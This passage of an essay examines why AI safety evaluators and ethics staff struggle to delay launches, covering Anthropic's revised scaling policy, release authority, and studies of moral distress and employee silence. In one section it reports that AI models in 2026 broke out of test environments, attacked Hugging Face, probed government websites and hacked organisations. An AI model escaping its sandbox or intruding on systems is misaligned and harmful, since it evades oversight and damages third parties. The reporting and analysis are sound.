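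Figures on the wider job market point to a loss of ethics roles. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig describes tracking "responsible technology" jobs for All Tech Is Human, a non-profit. Ethicists, algorithm auditors and diversity specialists held 58 per cent of these jobs in 2021 and 8 per cent in 2025. By 2025, technical roles in compliance and regulation made up 66 per cent. Donig adds that companies increasingly hire the remaining ethicists on temporary contracts, without the power to influence how systems are built.

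Those percentages are shares of a changing total, so they don't show whether the number of ethics jobs fell. If the whole field grew about sevenfold, the number held steady. The figures also concern fairness, bias and social effects across the technology industry, so they are weak evidence of how many people test frontier models for catastrophic risks. They fit better with Donig's broader argument that companies now hire people to meet requirements and seldom to question what those requirements should be. A compliance officer can tell the evaluator whether five days breaks a rule, but if it doesn't, her objection falls outside his job.

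### Authority over release

At Thiokol the engineers had no vote on the launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the same division of labour unusually explicitly. Under version 3.0, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report on the models in use, which appears every three to six months. A separate group of internal reviewers looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then receive the report and the reviewers' comments and make "the ultimate determination" about the assessment and any plans to develop or release models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

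One reason to give executives the last word is that the report has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a specialist in biological weapons may know little about the benefits or about other dangers. Anthropic also shares the unredacted reports with most staff, so the evaluator could at least check whether her findings were still there after editing. But she can be the company's best judge of one risk and still have no part in deciding whether it is acceptable, a complaint Jameton's nurses also had about treatment decisions.

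A senior safety role doesn't always come with the power to veto a product. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (February 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, and her concern was about sexual content rather than catastrophic risks.

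### Competition

For more than two years, Anthropic had a policy that seemed to protect safety judgements from commercial pressure. Its if-then commitments required, for example, stricter safeguards if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

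Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

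The argument behind these reasons is that if one careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and called for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety case.

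The argument is reasonable up to a point, but every company can make it. If each one reasons that its own pause would only help its rivals, none of them will pause, even if all would prefer to. Anthropic acknowledges this collective action problem and asks for regulation to solve it. It also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replies that outsiders had misread the old pledge, because the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

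Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will make one too, delaying if necessary. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

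Under the old policy, an evaluator who wanted a delay could cite the company's own rule if the model had crossed a threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. Now she may also have to show that a delay would make the world safer, given what rivals are about to do. She knows little about rivals' models or safeguards, and her executives can't know much more. But the old rule was less useful to her than it looked, because many of the threshold questions had no clear answer.

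### When safety judgement prevailed

The same companies have also delayed work for safety reasons, most visibly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause after OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

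Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three organisations. A month later, it reported in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including senior technical leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week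 delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from these decisions. The company had first sold shares to the public only eleven days before. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its share price rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that investors always punish caution.

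The pause in releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that employees' warnings can stop a release, because the reports attribute it to researchers' concerns. Boisjoly had hoped for roughly this outcome the night before *Challenger* launched. Most of the other pauses followed break-ins or intrusions that outsiders could see, which strengthened the case for caution. The evaluator has no such incident to cite. Nobody can tell from these cases how often warnings succeed, because companies have good reason to announce a pause but very little reason to announce that they overruled someone.

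Anthropic's delay in November also shows that, after the February revision, the company could still stop without waiting for its rivals. But it stopped because its chief executive chose to. An employee who wants a pause that the chief executive doesn't want can no longer appeal to a pledge that binds them both.

### Why judgements about AI risk are hard to defend

Thiokol's managers could look at the same blackened grease as Boisjoly. AI researchers often see the same test results but disagree about how much danger they indicate. Chivers (2025) notes in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that most researchers expect AI to benefit humanity but see some chance of disaster. That leaves room for very different views about a particular model.

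For example, Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the biological risk is low. It also can't argue convincingly that the risk is high, because passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it has added safeguards in such cases as a precaution.

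The ambiguity makes a judgement harder to form. An honest evaluator may remain uncertain, which counts as moral distress only under the broad definition. If she does reach a view, her manager can find an equally qualified colleague who disagrees, and may side with that colleague in good faith. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) uses fourteen interviews about AI systems for combating human trafficking to argue that people's professions and institutions also shape which issues they recognise as ethical problems at all.

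The gravest harms also have no precedent. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean things like threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. With no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate, the evaluator can't offer a number that people at a launch meeting might accept. One kind of harm does now have precedents. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, mostly during security testing. Someone who had warned of this two years earlier would have had to argue from theory, but can now cite these cases. They are much less useful as evidence for a warning about an engineered pandemic.

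Safety work can bring a release closer. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted its policy to make safeguards "requirements for launching" new models. One result was a set of increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. The engineers who built them made the models safer, but by meeting the requirement they also removed an obstacle to selling the models. Suppose the evaluator's colleague builds such a filter but thinks the company should not release the model at all. He helps the launch if he works well, but if he stops, the company may launch later or launch on time with a worse filter.

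In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" and explains that he came to believe the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. That belief supports staying and building carefully, but it doesn't help the colleague judge when his careful work starts to do more for the launch than for safety. The staff whom Anthropic moved to safety projects in November were in an easier position because their work came with a delay.

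Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so delaying a launch can also cost employees money. The sums can be large because frontier AI companies have become so valuable. OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its own shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, ETV Bharat reports. Suppose the evaluator owns shares worth $2 million and expects a postponed launch to lower their price by a tenth. Asking for her three weeks could cost her $200,000, and it could cost her colleagues similar sums. If she decides that five days is enough, she can't be sure the money didn't influence her. If she objects, she is arguing against the financial interest of the people she needs to persuade.

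Her shares also give her a financial reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, and investors welcomed Anthropic's delay. None of these reports shows that owning shares changed anyone's judgement about a model. Such an influence is plausible, but researchers would need to study it directly.

### The dual-use agency gap

A researcher may have no say over what other people do with her work. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* calls this the "dual-use agency gap", the mismatch between researchers' ethical responsibility and their practical control. Dual-use research has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful applications. The paper is about military and surveillance uses, which often reach AI research through civilian channels, without a defence contract. It attributes the gap to "epistemic distance", the growing separation between where people do research and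 where others use it.

Suppose a doctoral student publishes a better method for following a person from one video camera to another. She tests it on public footage of pedestrians and releases the code. A company builds the code into a product, and a police force buys the product to follow protesters. Nobody asks her permission at any stage, and she may never find out. Training her to think harder about ethics would not help much, because she lacks a way to refuse.

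A student who can't see how her research will eventually be used has a harder time judging whether it is safe, and once the code is public, she will find it very hard to act on that judgement. Her only way to avoid the harm may be not to do the research. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a first-person account by early-career AI researchers, describes this kind of worry. They had read about the military use of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and about the links between academic papers and surveillance. They feared that research to improve AI would require complicity, and they became tense and watchful around cameras on their campus. When they raised their concerns, some established colleagues warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person", whose technical skills others would overlook.

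This account comes closer to describing moral distress than any press report about frontier companies, because it includes a moral worry, signs of strain and pressure from an institution. But the researchers were unwilling to push ethics out of their work for the sake of their careers, so the pressure did not fully stop them. They were also academics worried about surveillance, so their experience may not apply to people who test commercial models for catastrophic risks.

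In *Upstream Dual-Use*, Grasso explores a different hypothesis, that the problem starts well before anyone deploys a system. Choices about design, data and validation give an AI system an authority that institutions later rely on, and responsibility then shifts from people to the model. If this is right, researchers have more influence than the idea of a gap suggests, at least while they are building. The student could not have stopped the police force, but she could have decided what to test her method on and how confidently to describe its accuracy. The two views are compatible, since a person can have influence early on and almost none later.

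The evaluator is closer to deployment than the student because she works for the company that releases the model and can, in principle, talk to the people who decide. Before launch, her main limitation is that she doesn't make the decision. After launch, she also knows less about how the model is used, because customers find uses she didn't test and her employer may sign contracts she never sees.

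*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes ways to give researchers back some control over how their work is used. Conferences could ask authors to name foreseeable military applications and say when they would object to deployment. Authors could attach conditions to their work, such as a ban on using it in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and institutions could write these conditions into licences. The paper acknowledges that institutions might lose licensing revenue and would need staff to check compliance, and that some researchers would resent the conditions as limits on their freedom. A condition printed in a paper but not in a licence would depend on professional norms, which a police force or an army has little reason to follow.

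## What have studies of people who build AI found?

Company documents and press reports seldom show how employees feel when an executive overrules them. A handful of researchers have observed people who build AI at work or asked them about it. They studied city employees, ethics specialists at large technology firms and software engineers of many kinds, but none set out to study the people who test models at frontier AI companies. Most of the people they studied worried about unfairness, privacy, surveillance or military use rather than catastrophe.

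### An AI team in a European city

Sonja Rattay and colleagues give the closest view of such work. In autumn 2023 Rattay, who has a background in design, spent five weeks with two technical teams in the innovation department of a large European city's administration. She helped with one of their projects and attended meetings online for a total of three months before and after her stay. She and her colleagues held 13 formal interviews and sat in on 30 team meetings and 15 other meetings. Their paper focuses on the team that kept using the city's ethics toolkit, and it uses pseudonyms for that team's five core members.

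The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data about five years earlier, and its own ethics experts had designed a workshop to help teams apply it. In the workshop, each team works around a large poster. They begin by writing down what the project is for and whom it should serve, and the answers often surprise people who have worked together for a long time. They then answer questions that connect the manifesto's values, such as transparency, to the project, score themselves on each value, and list the risks that come with the low scores. Finally, they think of ways to reduce those risks and write up the most important ones as a short brief, which they can cut off the poster and hang by their desks.

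Tanya, one of the ethics experts, explained that ordinary meetings have no place for a vague feeling that a project is slightly wrong. The workshop brings out these doubts by giving everyone a turn to voice them. In one session, about a project that would use a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), an AI specialist called Paul asked, "Why do we do this?" and wondered whether the city was automating something that people ought to do themselves. Teams often leave with more questions and open disagreements than they came with, and Rattay and colleagues note that some may feel overwhelmed at this point and give up on the toolkit.

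This team carried on, but its members worried that they were doing the work badly. In Rattay's first week, Paul asked her to tell the team what they were getting wrong. Rattay and colleagues interpret this as moral stress, which is anxiety about whether one can meet one's moral obligations. They found that it took different forms inside the team, in the wider organisation and in dealings with the city's residents.

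Inside the team, much of the burden fell on Nadine, a data scientist. She was its "Ethics Owner," a role Tanya advises each team to fill to keep the process going. The team planned its work in three-week periods and took up only tasks on a shared list, so it did not act on a workshop idea until she had rewritten it as a task with a first step. One idea was to design a route planner with a second kind of user in mind, someone with more complicated mobility needs. Nadine added that a designer had to take part, because the choice would shape the whole project and she feared that somebody would forget. The addition was sensible, but it meant that she was deciding alone how much the team's good intentions required of everyone. She disliked the title of Ethics Owner, which she said "feels heavy."

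Nadine's colleagues reviewed one another's work, made room for debate, and spoke up when a task wasn't really finished. Rattay et al. credit this kindness with easing some of the stress. An evaluator who had to turn her whole team's unease about a launch into specific requests for more tests would be in much the same position as Nadine and would need the same kind of help.

The stress had "nowhere to go" in the wider organisation. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments wanted the benefits of AI but, in the team's view, did not want to think about it. Senior managers asked for an internal version of ChatGPT, and the team kept asking who it was for. Legal staff handled compliance, but Johan, the project manager, described ideas that could meet every regulation and that he still had a gut feeling were bad. The team felt it had to judge which of these ideas were serious enough to raise,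 and a manager would then have to approve its choice. The workshops had made the engineers feel responsible for more than their jobs allowed them to change.

The team worried that its well-intended work might harm the city's residents. It had built a model that estimates the usable width of pavements, to help people in wheelchairs. The members realised that the same model could detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flower pots, so the city could use it to fine people without making the streets any easier to get through. Nadine later wondered whether the team's route planner would relieve other departments of the pressure to redesign the streets. The team had no authority over fines or streets, and Eli, a junior analyst, began moving parked bicycles out of the way herself.

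Through the workshops, the team turned ideas into scheduled work and pushed for changes to its projects, and it learnt to run the sessions without Tanya. It tried to make sure people recognised how the pavement model could be misused, planned to send officials data on obstacles, and wanted to tell the public whom the first version of the route planner would not help. But the workshops gave the team little power over whether a project should exist, and did not make the managers above it as aware of the issues as the team was.

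Rattay and colleagues regard moral stress as an unavoidable part of taking ethics seriously, and even as a sign of growth. They recommend debriefing sessions, supported by the organisation's leaders, in which people can admit to feeling inadequate. But they also warn that people left alone with the stress may cope by ignoring problems or resigning themselves to them. The fieldwork lasted only a few months, too short to show whether this team eventually grew from the stress or coped in those ways.

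The study also cannot show how much of the stress the workshops caused. Nobody measured the team's state of mind before the toolkit was introduced, and the researchers adopted the concept of moral stress only when they analysed their material. The team had known the manifesto for about six months, during the rush of interest after ChatGPT, which would have put the team under pressure anyway. Rattay and colleagues also treat moral distress as the nursing literature's name for moral stress. Most of what the team described was uncertainty about what was right or how far its duty went, which counts as moral distress under the broad definition but not under Jameton's.

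### Engineers who know what they would change

Jameton's definition fits a more recent set of interviews better. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports what AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations told lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu. The engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but couldn't because of deadlines, commercial pressure and rewards for speed. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

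Some of the obstacles came from ethics procedures themselves. Vlasceanu's paper uses the term "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal their commitment with policies and reports but don't consistently act on it. The evaluator could take part in something similar if her report listed every test she ran and satisfied the company's policy, even though five days were too few for the most important tests.

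These engineers made a moral judgement and faced a constraint on acting on it. It is less clear whether they also felt distress, because the announcement mentions that raising concerns can hurt a career but doesn't describe anger, guilt or lost sleep. It also doesn't give the number of people interviewed or explain how Vlasceanu found them. She and her colleagues plan a larger survey to test the findings.

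Vlasceanu concludes that more training for individual engineers will make no difference, because they already know and care about the ethical issues. Her interviews are weak support for such a general claim, because engineers who agree to a long conversation about ethics have probably thought about it more than their colleagues.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI systems, reports similar pressures. It draws on public documents and interviews with nine people who design, develop or govern such systems. The interviewees described having to justify time spent on fairness against deadlines and budgets, and their initial intentions to build responsibly weakened as projects went on. Without binding rules, each team or company decided for itself what fairness meant. Several interviewees therefore wanted common standards like those in the European Union's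 AI Act, and many saw such rules as a safeguard rather than a restriction.

This weakening of good intentions suggests how a conscientious engineer might gradually stop objecting without ever deciding to. But the dissertation is about where bias comes from and how to reduce it, and nine interviews are too few to show how often intentions weaken in this way.

### Ethics specialists at large companies

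Nadine looked after ethics on top of her ordinary job, but large technology companies have also employed people to do this work full-time. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people about that work. Most worked, or had worked, on "responsible AI" teams, which look for problems such as a product that serves some groups of people worse than others. Four were machine-learning staff without that focus, interviewed to learn how the ethics staff looked from outside.

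Product teams were mostly friendly, but the ethics staff had to rely on persuasion because they could not require changes. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help people make a better product. The teams Sam approached had no time before a launch, though they were not hostile. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay its release.

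Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which ethics work rarely improved. James, a doctoral student on an internship, had to look for proof that making a platform less engaging would save the company more money than it cost. He never saw evidence that strong. His team had three bosses in three months, so he struggled to find out what the company had already tried.

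The ordinary process had no step at which someone could stop a launch on ethical grounds, so anyone who asked for this did so at their own risk. Ali and colleagues call this the "individualization of risk". Their clearest case is Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He expected that if a launch had a problem, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to become a whistleblower, without any protection. He said the company did not really acknowledge the stress this caused him, and he left. Moral stress describes his condition better than moral distress does, because he was suffering before anyone had overruled him, from doubt that he could do his duty when the time came.

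Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said the most committed ethics workers were often people who had experienced discrimination. They felt a stronger need to object and took a greater risk when they did.

Siva, a director at a large company who did not work on ethics, saw no such problem. He had never consulted the fairness team, and he said ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have believed what he said, in which case he felt no moral distress, and a survey of managers like him would find very little of it.

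Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part would not let the interviewer record them. The most frightened employees probably stayed away, which would make the study understate the problem, but people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, which would have the opposite effect. Readers cannot tell from the interviews which effect was larger.

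### Software engineers beyond the largest companies

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, looked beyond AI specialists. In 2022 they used Twitter, programming sites and a developers' meetup to find people who had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. Only one interviewee worked for a "Big Tech" company at the time, although most were building some kind of "smart" machine. Military uses were the most frequent concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

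The response to a concern depended partly on how much of the employer's business it called into question. One engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. Several serious crane accidents had made everybody nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. He also worked on software that decided which properties could get flood insurance. The software was going to round off the properties' coordinates, and he saw that this would wrongly exclude some people. He proposed that it return "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

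In both cases he had found an error and could suggest a fix. Objecting to a whole business is harder. An engineer at a payday lender said that raising his objection would have meant asking the founders to shut the company down, and that they would have just let him leave.

The interviews contain the most direct evidence of distress in any of these studies. The engineer from the insurance project had left several jobs over ethical concerns, and was once so upset by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after an attempt to raise a concern failed. The engineer was clear about what he thought was right and faced clear constraints on acting on it, so his experience fits even Jameton's narrow definition. He also said he had become cynical and kept his distance in new jobs, so it would be easier to leave if someone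 asked him to do something unethical. This is close to moral residue, because one episode changed how he approached the next.

However, much of the paper's most vivid testimony comes from this one man. Widder and colleagues had asked specifically for people with ethical concerns, and they acknowledge that their results can't show how widespread any concern is. Participants were also recalling events, sometimes long afterwards, and may have described their own part in them as clearer or braver than it was.

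Money and immigration status affected what people felt able to do. One interviewee could manage without his pay because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country. Well-paid engineers with scarce skills are in a better position than most workers, but their circumstances vary widely.

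Finding people with similar concerns also helped. One interviewee looked for them in the employer's staff directory, started reading and discussion groups, and later reported feeling "so much more grounded" after finding a community in AI ethics. According to *Excuses, Excuses*, which reviews earlier studies of developers, this is unusual. Developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but they lack a strong community where they can bring their choices for ethical scrutiny.

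### How common the conflicts are

Interviews can't show how many people face such conflicts. For the think tank Doteveryone's report *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) asked 1,010 technology workers in the United Kingdom whether they had seen decisions at work about the design, creation or marketing of a technology that they thought could harm people or society. AI workers were about twice as likely as technology workers in general to say yes.

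| | All technology workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen a potentially harmful decision | 28% | 59% |
| Left the company as a result, among those who had seen one | 18% | 27% |
| Left for this reason, as a share of the whole group | 5% | 16% |
| Wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products | 63% | 81% |
| Called revenue and growth the greatest barrier to doing so | 15% | 23% |
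| Called their own or colleagues' lack of interest the greatest barrier | 8% | 15% |

The third row follows from the first two. If 59 per cent of AI workers had seen such a decision and 27 per cent of those left, then 0.59 × 0.27, or about 16 per cent of all AI workers, had left a company for this reason. This figure comes from a subgroup of the sample. If 100 respondents had worked in AI, for example, it would represent only 16 people.

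The harms that respondents had in mind included addictive products, job losses, spying, poor safety and inadequate testing. One respondent complained that a company had rushed a product to market without testing it properly, which is close to the evaluator's complaint. The survey did not measure how distressed respondents were. It also took place three years before ChatGPT, when "working in AI" meant something rather different, so the figures are a poor guide to AI companies in 2026.

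Most respondents who had seen a potentially harmful technology decision spoke up. Of these technology workers, 51 per cent raised it with colleagues, 47 per cent went to a manager or the human resources department, and only 10 per cent did nothing. But raising it with a colleague can mean anything from a formal objection to a casual complaint, and the colleague may have had no more power than the respondent.

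Fifteen per cent of AI workers named a lack of interest, in themselves or their colleagues, as the main obstacle (last row of the table), which counts against Vlasceanu's claim that engineers already know and care. More of them blamed revenue and growth, so the survey still supports her emphasis on the organisation, but training might do some good. The AI workers also trusted company policies more than regulation, unlike technology workers as a whole and many of Malone-Gawu's participants.

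### What is missing for frontier AI companies

Researchers working in quite different organisations heard about the same constraints, above all deadlines, rewards for speed and a lack of authority. This agreement is the best reason to take such small studies seriously, but the evidence is not entirely independent. Ali and colleagues told participants beforehand that they were interested in organisational barriers, which probably led participants to think of some.

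There is much less evidence of distress than of constraint. None of these studies seems to have used an established scale for moral distress, so nobody can compare the engineers' distress with that of nurses. It is also unknown what proportion of constrained engineers are distressed rather than annoyed or indifferent. For example, the engineer who vomited before work could have given the same answer to Doteveryone's question as an indifferent colleague.

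It is also uncertain how well findings about fairness apply to catastrophic risk. Ali and colleagues' participants struggled when engineers asked what score would make a model fair enough to release. The evaluator has a harder question, because she has to say what chance of a pandemic is acceptable. The man who worked on flood insurance could at least identify the people his client's software would turn away.

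In other respects, the evaluator may be better off. Many of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed were contractors or worked for companies outside the technology industry, where few people shared their concerns. A frontier AI company has whole teams working on safety, so she can probably find someone who understands her objection. But the city team also had understanding colleagues, and its members remained anxious because those colleagues had no more authority than they did.

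There appears to be no published survey of distress or mental health specifically among safety staff at frontier AI companies, though companies may have run their own without publishing the results. The closest available figures cover people who work on AI safety generally. The mathematician Spencer Greenberg described them on a podcast, and *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them. Among respondents, 68 per cent had difficulty switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout, 56 per cent reported guilt and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical disorder, and chronic strain was more typical.

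Guilt comes closest to moral distress, but the figure doesn't show what people felt guilty about. A respondent might feel guilty for taking a weekend off when the stakes seem so high, or for helping to release a model she thinks is dangerous. Only the second kind of guilt is likely to involve moral distress, and more time off would do little to relieve it.

Readers of the post disagreed about where the strain comes from. One compared the figures with surveys of early-career academics, 51 per cent of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. This reader suspected that long hours, perfectionism and competition for status explained much of the strain, and that people in AI safety found it flattering to blame the importance of their work. Another replied that AI safety is better funded than academia but has similar rates of anxiety and loneliness. Someone answered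 that much of the field depends on short fellowships and grants, so its members often have no more job security than junior academics. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions. Insecure work would also be a less convincing explanation for strain among evaluators with permanent jobs at frontier companies. Without separate figures for them, nobody can tell whether they are under less strain or a different kind.

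## Why do troubled employees stay silent?

Most technology workers in the Doteveryone survey who had seen a potentially harmful decision told somebody about it. Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern with someone who could act on it, so telling somebody doesn't always count. The evaluator has complained to her manager, who can't move the launch date. The executives can, but all they will get from her is her report. Whether she asks to speak to them before they decide depends largely on whether she thinks it is safe and whether she thinks it will change anything.

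### Is it safe, and will it change anything?

In *Organizational silence*, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) used that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. Differences in individual courage can't explain why most people in an organisation would keep quiet at the same time, so Morrison and Milliken argued that employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

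*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short version of their article, describes how senior managers lead employees to believe that speaking up is pointless. Senior managers dislike criticism, and criticism from subordinates also threatens their authority. Some assume that employees care mainly about themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. They therefore ask few people for an opinion and attribute objections to self-interest or misunderstanding. Employees compare experiences and conclude that there is no point in objecting, and the managers mistake their silence for consensus.

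Employees who discuss their experiences with each other can also come to overestimate the risk of speaking up. Suppose an engineer criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion for an unrelated reason. Her colleagues connect the two events, and the story spreads until the whole department believes that critics don't get promoted. Employees who read that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed a product might draw a similar lesson, even if the company's denial is true.

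Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worse in companies with many layers of management, and in fiercely competitive markets where resources are shrinking. Frontier AI companies face fierce competition but have plenty of money, so the theory makes no clear prediction about them. The 2000 article based the theory on earlier research and did not test it.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought was important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking to the people above them. Most gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

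| Reason for silence | Interviewees who gave it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking would make no difference | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Worry about harming someone else | 8 |
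| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

More people feared being labeled than being punished. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label can harm an employee even if no manager decides to punish her. Colleagues trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, which makes her job harder and hurts her career. If product teams come to see the evaluator as the person who delays launches, they may stop inviting her to the early meetings where she learns what the next model will be able to do. A rule against retaliation would not help her much, because leaving her out of those meetings would not break it.

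The interviewees were part-time business students at one American university, most of them fairly young, who had volunteered for a chance to win a restaurant voucher. They had most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a boss or colleague. Only eight mentioned a question of ethics or fairness. One, a man in financial services, thought his firm was pushing out a co-worker without explanation. He said he had felt "a moral imperative to act" but had done nothing because he feared losing his job or falling out of favour. His case comes close to Jameton's definition of moral distress, because he had judged what was right but fear kept him from doing it.

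The 85 per cent figure is consistent with the Doteveryone survey, because someone who speaks up about most problems can still remember one occasion when she didn't.

Whether it feels safe to speak also depends on the team. The management researcher Amy Edmondson popularized the term "psychological safety" with a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined it as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. The evaluator may feel safe speaking up among other evaluators but not at the launch meeting.

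Edmondson had come to the subject through research on drug errors in hospitals. She expected better-run nursing units to make fewer errors, but their records showed more. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes. An executive who sees many concerns from one evaluation team and none from another should therefore hesitate before deciding which team has the bigger problem.

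Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled the results of 162 papers and found that voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding concerns or ideas) are almost independent. The average correlation between them was −0.15, which means that differences in how often people speak up account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in how much they withhold. An evaluator can suggest improvements to the tests every week and still never mention that she thinks a launch is wrong.

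In the pooled results, psychological safety was more closely related to silence, and the belief that one's opinion has an effect was more closely related to voice. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. If this pattern holds at an AI company, reassuring staff that they won't suffer for speaking may lead them to hold back less, but it won't give them much reason to volunteer anything unless they also see results.

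Warnings may be harder to voice than suggestions. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarises this research, a 2023 review by Morrison reports that people feel more anxious after warning of a problem, but prouder after proposing an improvement. The evaluator's request for three weeks is both a warning and a suggestion, and how she feels about making it may depend on which her listeners take it as.

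*A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* questions the assumption that people always weigh the risk and effect of speaking up before they decide whether to do it. They may instead follow rules they picked up long ago and have never examined. Detert and Edmondson described several of these in 2011, including the rule that nobody should take a problem to the boss without solid data or a solution. This rule is particularly hard on the evaluator, because the problem she wants to complain about is also the reason she lacks solid data.

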